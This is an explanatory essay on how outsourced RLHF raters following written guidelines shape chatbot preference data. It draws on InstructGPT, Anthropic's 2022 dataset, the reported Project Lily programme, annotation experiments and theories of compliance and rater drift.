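# How outsourced raters who follow written guidelines shape preference data

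## How written guidelines become preference data

Companies that develop chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini pay people to judge the chatbots' answers, and train their models on the judgments. A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next words across a very large body of text. Pre-training alone produces a model that continues text as its sources would, including abusive and false passages. To move the model towards answers that users would want, developers have people compare two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the best one. The recorded choices are called preference data. Developers rely on comparisons because most people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, and because nobody has a formula for what makes an answer good.

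Developers usually train models on such data through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks into four steps. First, people rank several of a model's outputs by some criterion. Second, the developer combines the rankings wherever more than one person judged the same output. Third, the developer trains a reward model, a second model that can score any output. Finally, the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce higher-scoring outputs.

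The people who rank answers are mostly contractors. An outside firm, the vendor, recruits, pays and checks these raters, who follow the developer's written guidelines on what counts as a better answer. A rater can follow a guideline while thinking it mistaken (compliance without endorsement). This raises the questions of what such a rating records and whether many such ratings push the preference data, and the models trained on it, in one consistent direction.

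### From the contract to a stored preference

A dataset starts with a contract between developer and vendor. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, describes a fairly small contract, worth about $500,000. The two sides agree on the instructions, and the vendor then delivers ratings in weekly batches over about six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and the developer expects to discard more data from them than from later weeks. The instructions are intricate documents with priorities and corner cases, and writing them has become a job of its own. In *AI Rater Guidelines Writer*, an advertisement for work at an unnamed AI lab, the recruiter hackajob seeks linguists and instructional designers who can turn ambiguous requirements into rules that raters apply consistently, including in edge cases.

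Vendors find the raters. Mercor, one of the largest, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Google uses GlobalLogic, which is owned by Hitachi. Thousands of GlobalLogic raters work on the Gemini chatbot and Google's AI summaries of search results, according to a Guardian investigation quoted in Casilli (2025), *The Guardian Did the Right Thing*. Applicants to the big platforms commonly have a video interview with an AI avatar, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*. Those who pass receive their work as "tasks", self-contained units that usually have a time limit.

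Suppose a rater is given a message from a user who has just lost a job and wants help with a cover letter. Answer A is a competent draft. Answer B is the same draft with an opening line in which the chatbot claims to know how it feels to lose a job. The guidelines forbid answers that claim personal experience. The rater finds B kinder and thinks most users would too, but chooses A because the rule is clear.

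The interface may let the rater grade the choice, for instance on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert notes that developers generally reduce these grades to a binary label before training. The final record contains only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The chosen answer may still be poor, since the rater only had to judge it better than the other one. The record also omits the rater's reasons. A rater who chose A because of a guideline leaves the same record as one who disliked B's opening line and would have chosen A without any guideline.

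Before the data reaches training, the vendor or developer may check it. One check uses gold items, whose correct ratings the vendor or developer has set in advance. The checker mixes them into ordinary tasks and counts how often each rater gives the set rating. An agreement score measures how often raters who judge the same item independently make the same choice. Some versions, such as Cohen's kappa, correct for the agreement expected by chance. In a reviewer audit, a more senior rater reads a sample of finished tasks and accepts, corrects or returns them. These checks catch careless work, but they also give raters a reason to rate as the checker would.

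### From stored preferences to scores

The reward model has to turn a pile of binary choices into scores. Most developers do this with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It links the scores of two answers to the probability that a rater prefers one of them:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

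The right-hand side is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

Suppose the reward model scores the two cover letters, giving A 2.0 and B 0.9. The difference is 1.1, exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1/1.33, or about 75%. Training compares this prediction with the rater's stored choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that choice, which is about 0.29 if the rater chose A and about 1.39 if the rater chose B. Each choice moves the scores towards the rater's preference, and it moves them more if the model had given that choice a lower probability. If three in four raters choose A, these adjustments balance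 at a difference of about 1.1, and the scores stay there.

The formula accounts for how often raters chose A but not why, so a majority that merely applied the rule about personal experience produces the same gap in scores as a majority that believed in it. In the last step, the developer uses the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, and the chatbot's answers shift towards A. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, train the chatbot on the stored pairs without a separate reward model, but they start from the same records.

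### InstructGPT: raters who stand in for researchers

The best-documented case is InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built the model with about 40 contractors it found through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. Most of the contractors were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia.

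OpenAI chose its raters largely for how closely their judgments matched those of its own researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive passages in texts the researchers had already labelled, and ranked model answers the researchers had also ranked. They wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers made the final choice subjectively, with soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on both flagging and comparisons, and a grade of 6 for the written replies. A candidate whose views about good answers were consistent but different from the researchers' would have done badly on the comparisons.

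The hired raters worked from instructions that OpenAI revised during the project, and they asked the researchers about edge cases in a shared chat room. The published excerpt calls for answers that are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" and defines each term. Helpful answers use clear language, address the question the user meant to ask, and do not ramble. Truthful answers do not invent details in a summary, and they correct a false premise rather than leave it unchallenged with a vaguer reply. Harmless answers give no bad real-world advice and contain no sexual or violent content that the user did not request.

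When helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness conflict, raters should in most cases prefer the more truthful and harmless answer. They should choose the more helpful one only if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine, law or a loan application. In borderline cases, they should ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them, then use their best judgment. All 19 raters who answered a voluntary survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear.

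However, the excerpt comes from the final evaluations. While the raters were producing the training data, OpenAI had them put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. Raters who did both tasks therefore later worked under nearly the opposite priorities. Their own convictions presumably hadn't reversed, but the researchers had changed the instructions and wanted the ratings to change accordingly.

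In each task, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so one person's reading of a rule on one prompt could affect dozens of comparisons. Most comparisons had only one rater because of cost, so the data usually doesn't show where a second rater would have disagreed.

The training raters disagreed fairly often. When several of them judged the same item, they agreed 72.6% of the time; random choice between two answers, with no ties, would give 50%. Ouyang and colleagues regard the figure as high for such an open-ended task, and it matches the 73% that an earlier OpenAI project found among researchers comparing summaries. A separate group of raters, who had not been screened and produced no training data, agreed slightly more often, 77.3% of the time. Screening for similarity to the researchers was evidently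 not needed to get raters who agreed with one another. Shared instructions or ordinary shared taste might explain the agreement. The study cannot separate the two because OpenAI did not have anyone rate the same answers without the instructions or under different ones, and its researchers call for more work on how instructions affect ratings.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", the InstructGPT paper, says the model was aligned to the raters' preferences, as shaped by the instructions, by the fact that this was a paid job, and by who was paying. The researchers add that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", because they wrote the instructions and answered the raters' questions about edge cases.

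### Anthropic's 2022 dataset: raters left to their own judgment

In the same spring, Anthropic described a dataset for which, in contrast, it had let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did not try to define these terms and "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". The raters held open-ended conversations with a model and picked one of two replies at each turn. In one set of conversations, they asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which served as the example to avoid. They produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm.

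Anthropic also selected its raters differently. It began with experienced US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, roughly 20 of whom produced about 80% of the data, and decided whom to keep by reading their side of the conversations. Its researchers guessed that people who wrote well and raised interesting subjects would also judge well, so they did not filter raters for agreement with the researchers' own choices. When the researchers later compared labels on some 320 items, they agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time, which they call poor compared with OpenAI's results.

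The ten-point gap between 63% and 73% can't be read as the effect of guidelines, because the two numbers measure different things. Anthropic measured agreement between researchers and raters, while OpenAI measured agreement among raters, and the prompts, models and people also differed. Bai and colleagues also suspected that their 320 items were an unlucky sample. Their raters did have some instructions, since Anthropic told them that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only replies that were both honest and helpful.

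Anthropic processed the choices in much the same way. The interface recorded how strongly a rater preferred a reply, but Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight. It then tested the logistic formula by checking how often the reward model picked the reply that raters had preferred at each size of score difference. For models trained on helpfulness alone, the results matched the formula very closely. The scores therefore accurately summarized the raters' choices, which in this case the raters had made mostly using their own judgment. Coyne contrasts the purposes of the two groups, saying that OpenAI's raters extended the researchers' judgment to cases the researchers had no time for, while Anthropic's supplied evidence of their own.

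### Present practice: Project Lily

Much less is public about how developers collect ratings now. According to Lambert, as of 2026 nobody has released an open model with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Developers also use AI systems to produce some of their comparisons, but don't disclose how many. Outsiders therefore depend on leaks, and the most detailed recent one concerns OpenAI.

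In September 2026 the technology site 404 Media obtained instruction guides, internal chat channels and the rating system of an OpenAI programme known internally as Project Lily. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that hundreds of contractors work on it. Each rater reads a real user's conversation with ChatGPT, from which OpenAI has tried to strip personal details, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of answers that ChatGPT has generated. The ratings run from one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a retelling of the investigation. Neither account covers how OpenAI converts the ratings for training. Lambert describes one simple method, pairing the highest-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower-rated one, which would produce the same kind of record as a direct comparison.

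Under the guide's general standard, which could have been written in 2022, an excellent answer understands what the user intends, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The specific rules are narrower. Raters should mark down flattery, patronising tones, surplus emojis and stock chatbot phrasing. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* describes a rule against pretending to be human. ChatGPT may report that it found some information, but it may not speak "as a chef" or tell a user that it knows what something is like. Although the general standard mentions accuracy, raters flag only obvious mistakes and do not otherwise grade it. Their scores must therefore mainly reflect tone, style and fit with the request, on which raters probably have their own tastes and OpenAI has firm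 preferences. A rater complained to 404 Media that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves, but this claim comes from a single anonymous worker.

OpenAI engages these raters indirectly through Mercor, which organises the work and recruits them through another firm, Crossing Hurdles, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian-language summary of the investigation. A rater in North America reported earning more than $50 an hour. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that people also review real conversations for its models if users have switched on the relevant setting.

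A second 404 Media report later that month cited an internal document that mentions OpenAI-related projects with more than 10,000 contractors, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. InstructGPT's 40 raters could ask the researchers who had written the rules about doubtful cases. On the newer projects, some of the contractors audit the others, and part of their job is to spot raters who have handed the task to an AI tool, a practice for which vendors dismiss people.

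## What a rating records when the rater is following instructions

When the rater chose the plainer cover letter because of the rule about personal experience, despite thinking the other letter kinder, they complied with the guidelines without endorsing them. Compliance means giving the rating the guidelines call for, whatever one thinks of them. Endorsement means agreeing that they pick out the better answer. A rater may agree with a rule but break it through carelessness, or think it silly and apply it perfectly for months. Endorsement can also vary from case to case, since someone may accept a rule in general but think it gives the wrong result for a particular pair. Endorsing a rule is also different from accepting the developer's right to make it, just as a referee can dislike the offside law and still accept that football's governing body is entitled to write it.

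Indifference, misunderstanding and error are easy to confuse with disagreement. An indifferent rater has no view about which letter is better, so she overrides no preference of her own when she follows the rule. A rater who misunderstands the rule may think it bans all sympathy, so she will choose the right letter here but wrongly mark down "I'm sorry to hear that" in her next task. A rater who makes an error means to click A and clicks B. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classes inattention, unclear guidelines and mistakes as noise that better methods can reduce, and distinguishes them from disagreement that arises because a task makes people draw on their own beliefs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that the same person may judge differently as her state changes during the work, so a rater whose choices change may not have changed her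 mind about the rule.

Legal philosophers have studied how people can sincerely apply a standard they don't hold. McBride (2017), in *Detached Statements*, discusses Joseph Raz's example of a meat-eater who tells his vegetarian friend that the friend should not eat a certain dish because it contains meat. The meat-eater sees nothing wrong with eating it. He is telling his friend what vegetarianism requires, and the friend understands this. Another vegetarian could use the same sentence to say what she thinks the friend really ought to do.

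On McBride's analysis, the vegetarian asserts that the friend ought not to eat the dish, while the meat-eater asserts only that the friend's conduct ought to fit his intentions, so that if he intends to live by vegetarian requirements, he leaves the dish alone. The meat-eater's claim can be true even if vegetarianism is a mistake. A rater who follows guidelines without endorsing them makes the same kind of detached statement, that A is better by these guidelines. The friend can tell which kind of statement he is hearing because he knows the speaker, but someone who reads a preference dataset usually can't tell which kind a rating records.

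### Four raters and one label

Suppose four raters receive the two cover letters and all choose A. Maria agrees with the rule, because she thinks a chatbot that claims to know how it feels to lose a job is deceiving someone vulnerable. Tom prefers B but chooses A because the rule says so. Daniel has not looked up the rule but guesses from past audits that his reviewer wants plain answers. Priya is behind on her tasks and clicks at random. The dataset gains four identical records, and each counts equally towards A's score.

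The raters would come apart only if something changed:

| Rater | Reason for choosing A | Choice if the developer drops the rule | Choice if the rule stays but the reviewer starts to favour warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | Agrees with the rule | A | A |
| Tom | The rule says so | B | A |
| Daniel | Guesses that the reviewer wants it | A, until the reviewer's habits change | B |
| Priya | None | Either, at even odds | Either, at even odds |

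Priya's ratings will be detectable over many tasks because she will agree with other raters no more often than chance. Maria and Tom can produce the same ratings for as long as the rule is in place.

Research on a simpler labelling task also shows that people can choose the same label for different reasons. In natural language inference, a rater reads one sentence and decides whether it makes a second sentence true, false or neither. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, had 48 people label 122 such items and explain their choices, with at least ten explanations per item. In 16 items, about 13%, raters gave the same label for very different reasons. In one item, the speaker is sick of winter, and the second sentence is "I'm so sick of summer." One rater called the second sentence false because the speaker was talking about winter.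 Another called it false because someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer. The explanations also revealed six responses whose writers had misread the sentences, which the labels alone would not have shown.

For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), five people judged the same statements twice, once against a text and once against an image, and explained each judgment. Of 850 pairs of explanations, 234 kept both the label and a similar reason, while 157 kept the label but changed the reason. The sample covered only items on which the pattern of disagreement had shifted between text and image, so the share with the same label but a different reason would probably be lower elsewhere. The raters were also all giving their own readings. The two studies show that a label may not reveal the rater's reasons, but they don't show how often raters choose a label because of a rule they reject.

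A developer could ask raters to record when they disagree with the guidelines. In *Antisemitic Messages?* (2023), Jikeli, Karali and colleagues built a labelling tool that does this. Eight raters with training in the study of antisemitism judged tweets by the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition, even if their own differed. To label a tweet antisemitic, a rater had to select the section of the definition that applied. If she thought the tweet antisemitic but no section covered it, she labelled it not antisemitic and ticked a box to record that she disagreed with the definition for that tweet. She could also tick the box when the definition covered a tweet that she considered innocent. The researchers hoped that raters who could record disagreement would apply the definition more strictly. The tool shows that a rater's label and her agreement with the definition can be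 recorded separately, but the researchers do not report how often anyone ticked the box.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) identifies only one earlier method that required raters to say which guideline they had relied on, developed by Jikeli and colleagues. Raters' reasons are also hard to infer from their behaviour. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to record how raters read a prompt and two answers before choosing between them. It suggests that they may spend more effort confirming the quality of the answer they choose than the faults of the one they reject. The paper still considers it difficult to tell whether a disagreement comes from a different opinion, low confidence or careless work.

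### When disagreement with the rule matters

Whether Tom's silent disagreement does any harm depends on what the developer wants from him. Coyne distinguishes three roles. In extension, raters apply the developer's own judgment to cases that the developer has no time to decide. In evidence, their judgments give the developer a reason to believe something, either about a fact, such as whether a medication dose is right, or about a community's views, such as whether people find an expression offensive. In authority, raters settle a question because of who they are. They act as a "mini-legislature" drawn from the public, and the developer has reason to follow their decision even when it disagrees. The roles call for different designs:

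| Role | Whom to select | A suitable question | How to check the ratings | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the developer would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Gold items set by the developer; agreement among raters | A single majority label is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this answer true? | Agreement among raters | A single majority label is usually enough |
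| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who can tell what the community thinks | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither gold items nor agreement | The share of raters on each side |
| Authority | A random or representative group | Should the system be able to produce this answer? | Neither gold items nor agreement | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

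Coyne does not ask whether raters agree with their guidelines, but the roles imply an answer.

In extension, Tom's disagreement is harmless because the developer wants its own judgment applied and he applies it. InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of this role. Coyne recommends it for matters of style, where there is no fact about whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral and the company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. Many of Project Lily's rules concern style. If OpenAI wants only its own taste applied, a contractor who privately likes emojis but marks them down still gives it the ratings it wants.

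There is an exception, because a developer's preferences may depend on something outside the developer, such as what users want. Suppose the developer wants whichever letter users would find more helpful, and wrote the rule because it thought users disliked false claims of experience. It would then want to know that Tom believes most users would prefer B, but he doesn't report this belief when he follows the rule.

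If the developer wants evidence about a fact, compliance can make the ratings worthless. Coyne appeals to Condorcet's jury theorem, according to which a majority of independent judges, each more likely to be right than wrong, is more reliable than any one of them. Three raters who are each right 70% of the time and judge independently produce a correct majority about 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784). If all three copy the answer in the guidelines, their majority is right as often as the guidelines are, and adding more raters who do the same would not improve it.

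However, some facts are about the rules themselves. One of Coyne's examples of the evidence role is a 2022 DeepMind project whose raters judged whether answers broke rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". A rater can correctly report that an answer gives financial advice while seeing nothing wrong with it, just as the meat-eater can correctly report that a dish breaks the vegetarian's rule.

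A rater can provide two kinds of evidence about a community's views, and whether she agrees with her own ratings matters differently for each. She may be a good judge of what other people think, in which case her own opinion of the answer doesn't matter as long as the guidelines let her report what they think. Or she may be one member of a sample, and the developer is trying to measure her own reaction. If she suppresses that reaction to follow a rule, her rating doesn't record it, just as a poll doesn't record a respondent's opinion if the pollster tells her what to answer.

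Instructions do the most damage to raters' authority. Coyne calls a mixture of authority and extension "flatly inconsistent", because raters' decisions have standing only if the raters are independent, and developers remove that independence when they select raters for agreement, train them on worked examples and overrule them when they diverge. Guidelines can set the question or the procedure without removing it, just as a juror who dislikes the rules of evidence can still reach her own verdict. Raters lose their independence when the guidelines also determine the answer.

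Raters often cannot tell which of these roles they have. Coyne gives the example of InstructGPT's instruction to check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater might take this to mean by the company's policy, her own standards or the community's, and the resulting data would mix all three. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why raters in published studies so often disagree, though nobody seems to have tested the idea. The public can also be confused if a developer that wrote the rules and overruled its raters presents the results as independent human judgment. The developer may then appear to share responsibility for harmful answers when the responsibility is still its own.

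### An experiment with three sets of instructions

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) makes a related distinction between descriptive annotation, which encourages raters to give their own opinions, and prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply one belief set out in the guidelines. Descriptive data works like a detailed opinion survey, so disagreement between raters may reflect a difference of belief, which is what the researchers want to record. Prescriptive data suits a company that needs a model to enforce its content policy consistently, and disagreement is a sign that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need rewriting.

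Röttger and colleagues do not consider either approach better, but they warn against leaving the choice open, because the resulting data neither captures the range of beliefs nor applies one of them consistently. In *Hate Speech Criteria*, Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022) found this problem in existing hate speech datasets. Most were used to train classifiers and so needed consistent labels, but many relied on definitions loose enough that raters could apply their own views.

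Chatbot preference data can also be descriptive. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who were instructed to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences". Maria and Tom would have chosen different letters under that instruction. The paper notes that preference data collection often uses an external rubric instead.

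To compare the approaches, Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 raters in the UK through Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. All 60 labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The posts came from an older dataset in which three raters had judged most items. The researchers wanted posts that people would disagree about, so they used only those with a two-to-one vote, choosing 100 that the majority had called hateful and 100 that it had not.

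The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. They had a link to detailed guidelines and were asked to disregard their personal feelings. The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but had only one sentence of guidance, which defined hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group or its members for belonging to it.

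| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Average agreement is the share of rater pairs who gave a post the same label, averaged over the posts. It can mislead, because raters who use one label most of the time will often match by luck. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, corrects for this:

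κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement raters would reach if they kept their overall proportions of "hateful" and "not hateful" labels but assigned them to posts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The published figures imply that chance agreement was about 67% in the descriptive group, 71% in the prescriptive group and 68% in the control group. The descriptive raters therefore achieved only about 6.5 of the 33 percentage points available above chance, for a kappa of 0.20. The prescriptive raters achieved about 22 of 29, for a kappa of 0.78.

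After correcting for chance, the InstructGPT figure of 72.6% also represents stronger agreement than the control group's 72.5%. Chance agreement for InstructGPT is about 50%, so its kappa is roughly 0.45, three times the control group's.

The gap between the prescriptive and descriptive groups was far too large to attribute to chance in how raters were assigned (p < 0.001). Because assignment was random, both groups presumably began with a similar range of opinions, so many prescriptive raters must have given labels they would not have given if asked for their personal feelings. Raters in the control group also had to apply criteria, yet they agreed no more than the descriptive raters did, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little guidance fall back on their own views, and that comprehensive guidelines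 are needed to bring them into agreement. However, the control prompt also lacked the request to disregard personal feelings, so that request may explain some of the prescriptive group's higher agreement.

The experiment is good evidence that detailed rules can get people to apply a view they may not hold. It did not measure whether the prescriptive raters agreed with the criteria, and some may have been persuaded by them. A rater might also feel that a post is hateful, agree that it falls outside the criteria, and consider the criteria sensible for moderating a website. The raters gave yes-or-no labels for hate speech on posts chosen to be contentious. Guidelines could have a smaller effect when raters compare two chatbot answers under several competing rules, because they have more to weigh up.

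### When the rule becomes the rater's own view

Suppose Tom applies the rule about personal experience for a year. By the end, B's opening line strikes him as false and slightly creepy before he has thought about the rule. He now endorses the rule by the definition above, which depends only on what a rater thinks, not on how he came to think it. But it would be odd to treat his agreement as the same as Maria's, which the guidelines did not influence.

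In the 1950s, the psychologist Herbert Kelman developed terms for such changes. *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) describes three ways people accept influence. In compliance, they go along to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid a penalty. In identification, they do so to maintain a relationship or role that is part of how they see themselves. In internalization, they do so because the behaviour fits their own values. Kelman's "compliance" is narrower than the sense used here. It describes Daniel, who wants to please the reviewer. Tom in his first months may have been closer to identification, if he followed the rules because he thought a good rater should.

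Kelman predicted that compliance would appear when the influencing person can observe the behaviour, identification when the influenced person has the relationship or role in mind, and internalized behaviour whenever the relevant values are at stake. He tested this in an experiment, published in 1958, by playing recorded interviews about school desegregation to Black college freshmen. Some heard a speaker who controlled rewards and penalties, some an attractive speaker and some a credible one, while a control group heard a speaker with none of these qualities. The students then gave their opinions on three questionnaires, under different degrees of observation. The influence of the speaker who controlled rewards depended on surveillance, the attractive speaker's influence depended on reminders of him, and the credible speaker's influence depended on neither.

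We can check whether Tom has internalized the rule by seeing whether he also prefers chatbots that don't claim feelings when he uses one at home. If he prefers them only at work, he is still just following the rule for his job.

An earlier experiment by Kelman gives some reason to doubt that strict supervision changes what people believe. He gave seventh-grade pupils a message about comic books that contradicted their views, then had them write essays. Pupils who received strong instructions and a guaranteed reward for supporting the message conformed most in their essays, but those with more freedom changed their opinions more. Raters whose pay depends on audits may likewise conform closely and change their minds little. But the pupils received only one message, and a year of daily practice may affect raters in ways the experiment could not detect. Fieldworkers have met raters who find the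 prescribed labels obvious, though these raters may have agreed with the labels from the start.

Tom's conversion mostly helps a developer that wants raters to extend its own judgment, since he can now apply the spirit of the rule to cases it doesn't mention. It becomes a problem when the rule changes. OpenAI gave InstructGPT's raters nearly opposite priorities for training and for evaluation, and a rater who had absorbed the old priorities would have had to unlearn them.

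A developer that wants evidence has a harder problem. If Tom changed his mind because he read many conversations in which users took the chatbot's claims literally, his opinion may be better informed than it was. If repetition alone changed it, his agreement is sincere but only repeats the developer's own opinion. He would also be a poor member of a representative sample, because the people he is meant to represent have not spent a year applying the rule. Asking him whether he agrees with the rule would not show why he changed his mind. The developer would need to know what similar people who have never seen the guidelines think. Röttger and colleagues' descriptive group provided such a baseline for hate speech.

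## When disagreement with a rule becomes drift in the data

Tom likes the plain cover letter less, and whether he is wrong to choose it depends on what his rating should match. Ratings drift systematically when they depart from a target in the same direction, and collecting more ratings doesn't remove the drift. A claim that a dataset has drifted must therefore name the target. The three main candidates are the guidelines as written, what the developer meant by them, and what users or the raters themselves prefer.

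Tom's rating is correct by the guidelines as written, and probably also what the developer meant, if the rule was written to stop chatbots from posing as people. But if most users would prefer the warmer letter, his rating departs from their preferences, and so does every other rating that follows the rule. Raters who disagreed with the rules but followed them perfectly would therefore cause no drift from the guidelines, but perhaps a great deal from what people like. Agreeing with the rule would not change this, since Maria's rating is as far from users' preferences as Tom's.

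A rule's wording can also differ from its purpose. Suppose a user asks for a short story narrated by a chef, and one answer opens with "I have worked in kitchens for twenty years." A rater who applies the rule literally will mark this answer down, though the developer surely wasn't thinking of fiction. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) similarly distinguishes between an AI agent doing what someone instructs and doing what they intend, and adds that a clearly expressed intention may still be faulty.

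InstructGPT's training instructions put helpfulness first, but Ouyang and colleagues describe truthfulness and harmlessness as "what we really care about", so raters who followed the instructions exactly were applying priorities that the researchers did not ultimately hold. The researchers also told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and the finished model sometimes hedged on easy questions. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that there were too many unpredictable factors, including the size and weight of the ball. The researchers suspect that raters rewarded hedging because of the instruction and that the reward model learned to do the same. They did not test this, but if they are right, raters made the data less like what OpenAI intended by following its instructions.

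A model's users can also want different things. Ouyang and colleagues note that a business that builds a product on the model may want people to spend as long as possible on its platform, but those people may not want to.

### A constant lean and a change over time

In research on rating, "drift" usually means change over time. Psychometricians, who study exams and other tests, distinguish it from severity, a rater's tendency to mark everyone down. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* extends a standard model of severity to raters who become harsher or more lenient as they go on. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* calls this change "differential rater functioning over time". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift", in which labels change over time, separately from raters' taste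 for long answers or for fluent wrong ones. Systematic drift, as defined above, includes both biases that change and biases that stay constant, since a constant bias can take the data as far from its target as a growing one.

If the developer knows when raters made their ratings, a change over time can show up in the data. A constant lean is harder to detect because it produces no such change, so the developer needs an outside baseline.

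Such changes have appeared in several labelling projects, though none of them collected preferences between chatbot answers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each labelled 200 images in sequence, with ten attention checks mixed in. It identifies 18 workers whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of the session. It also looks closely at three workers, two of whom passed the attention checks while their accuracy changed gradually.

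Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Over seven batches of 500 tweets, agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 to 0.60. Two of the students also gave increasingly long runs of the same label, which may mean they had stopped thinking about each tweet. This is evidence that the students' labelling changed, but not that it changed in a shared direction. Falling agreement means their judgments were moving apart, whereas raters who drift together may agree as often as before, or more often.

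Having annotators label some items twice can show which way their judgments have changed. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, annotators marked passages they found annoying and unknowingly labelled some passages twice. One annotator called 5.6% of the passages from 2026 annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. On 80 repeated passages, the annotator changed two labels to "annoying" and none the other way, which is far too few changes to rule out chance.

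The rules can change as well as the raters. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) distinguishes updates, which clarify the guidelines and leave earlier labels valid, from modifications, which contradict earlier rules or labels. After a modification, raters who follow the guidelines will abruptly start choosing differently, and the developer may have to review or discard the old ratings. If it keeps them, the dataset will contain ratings that follow two different versions of the rules. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* therefore suggests checking whether sudden shifts in ratings coincide with new guidelines, new model versions or changes in vendor policy before attributing them to the raters' state.

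### The case for drift in five premises

The argument that raters' disagreement with the rules produces systematic drift needs five premises:

1. Some raters do not endorse the rules they apply.
2. The rules leave some cases open, or nobody observes how much effort raters make.
3. Where they have this room, the raters who do not endorse the rules lean in the same direction.
4. The vendor's and developer's checks do not remove the lean.
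5. Training on the ratings teaches the lean to the model.

If all five conditions hold, the data drifts from what the developer meant. It also drifts from the written guidelines wherever raters break a clear rule without anyone noticing. The data can drift from users' preferences much more easily, because raters can cause this just by following rules that users would dislike.

Each step of the argument can fail, with a different result. If every rater accepted the rules, the data might still lean, but not because of disagreement. If the rules settled every case and someone checked every rating, Tom would keep his opinion but couldn't act on it. If some dissenting raters wanted a warmer chatbot and as many wanted a colder one, their departures from the rules would cancel out, making the data noisier without shifting it either way. If the checks removed the lean, the developer would lose some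 money on rejected ratings but would train on sound data. And if training did not pick up the lean, the dataset would have drifted without affecting the chatbot's users.

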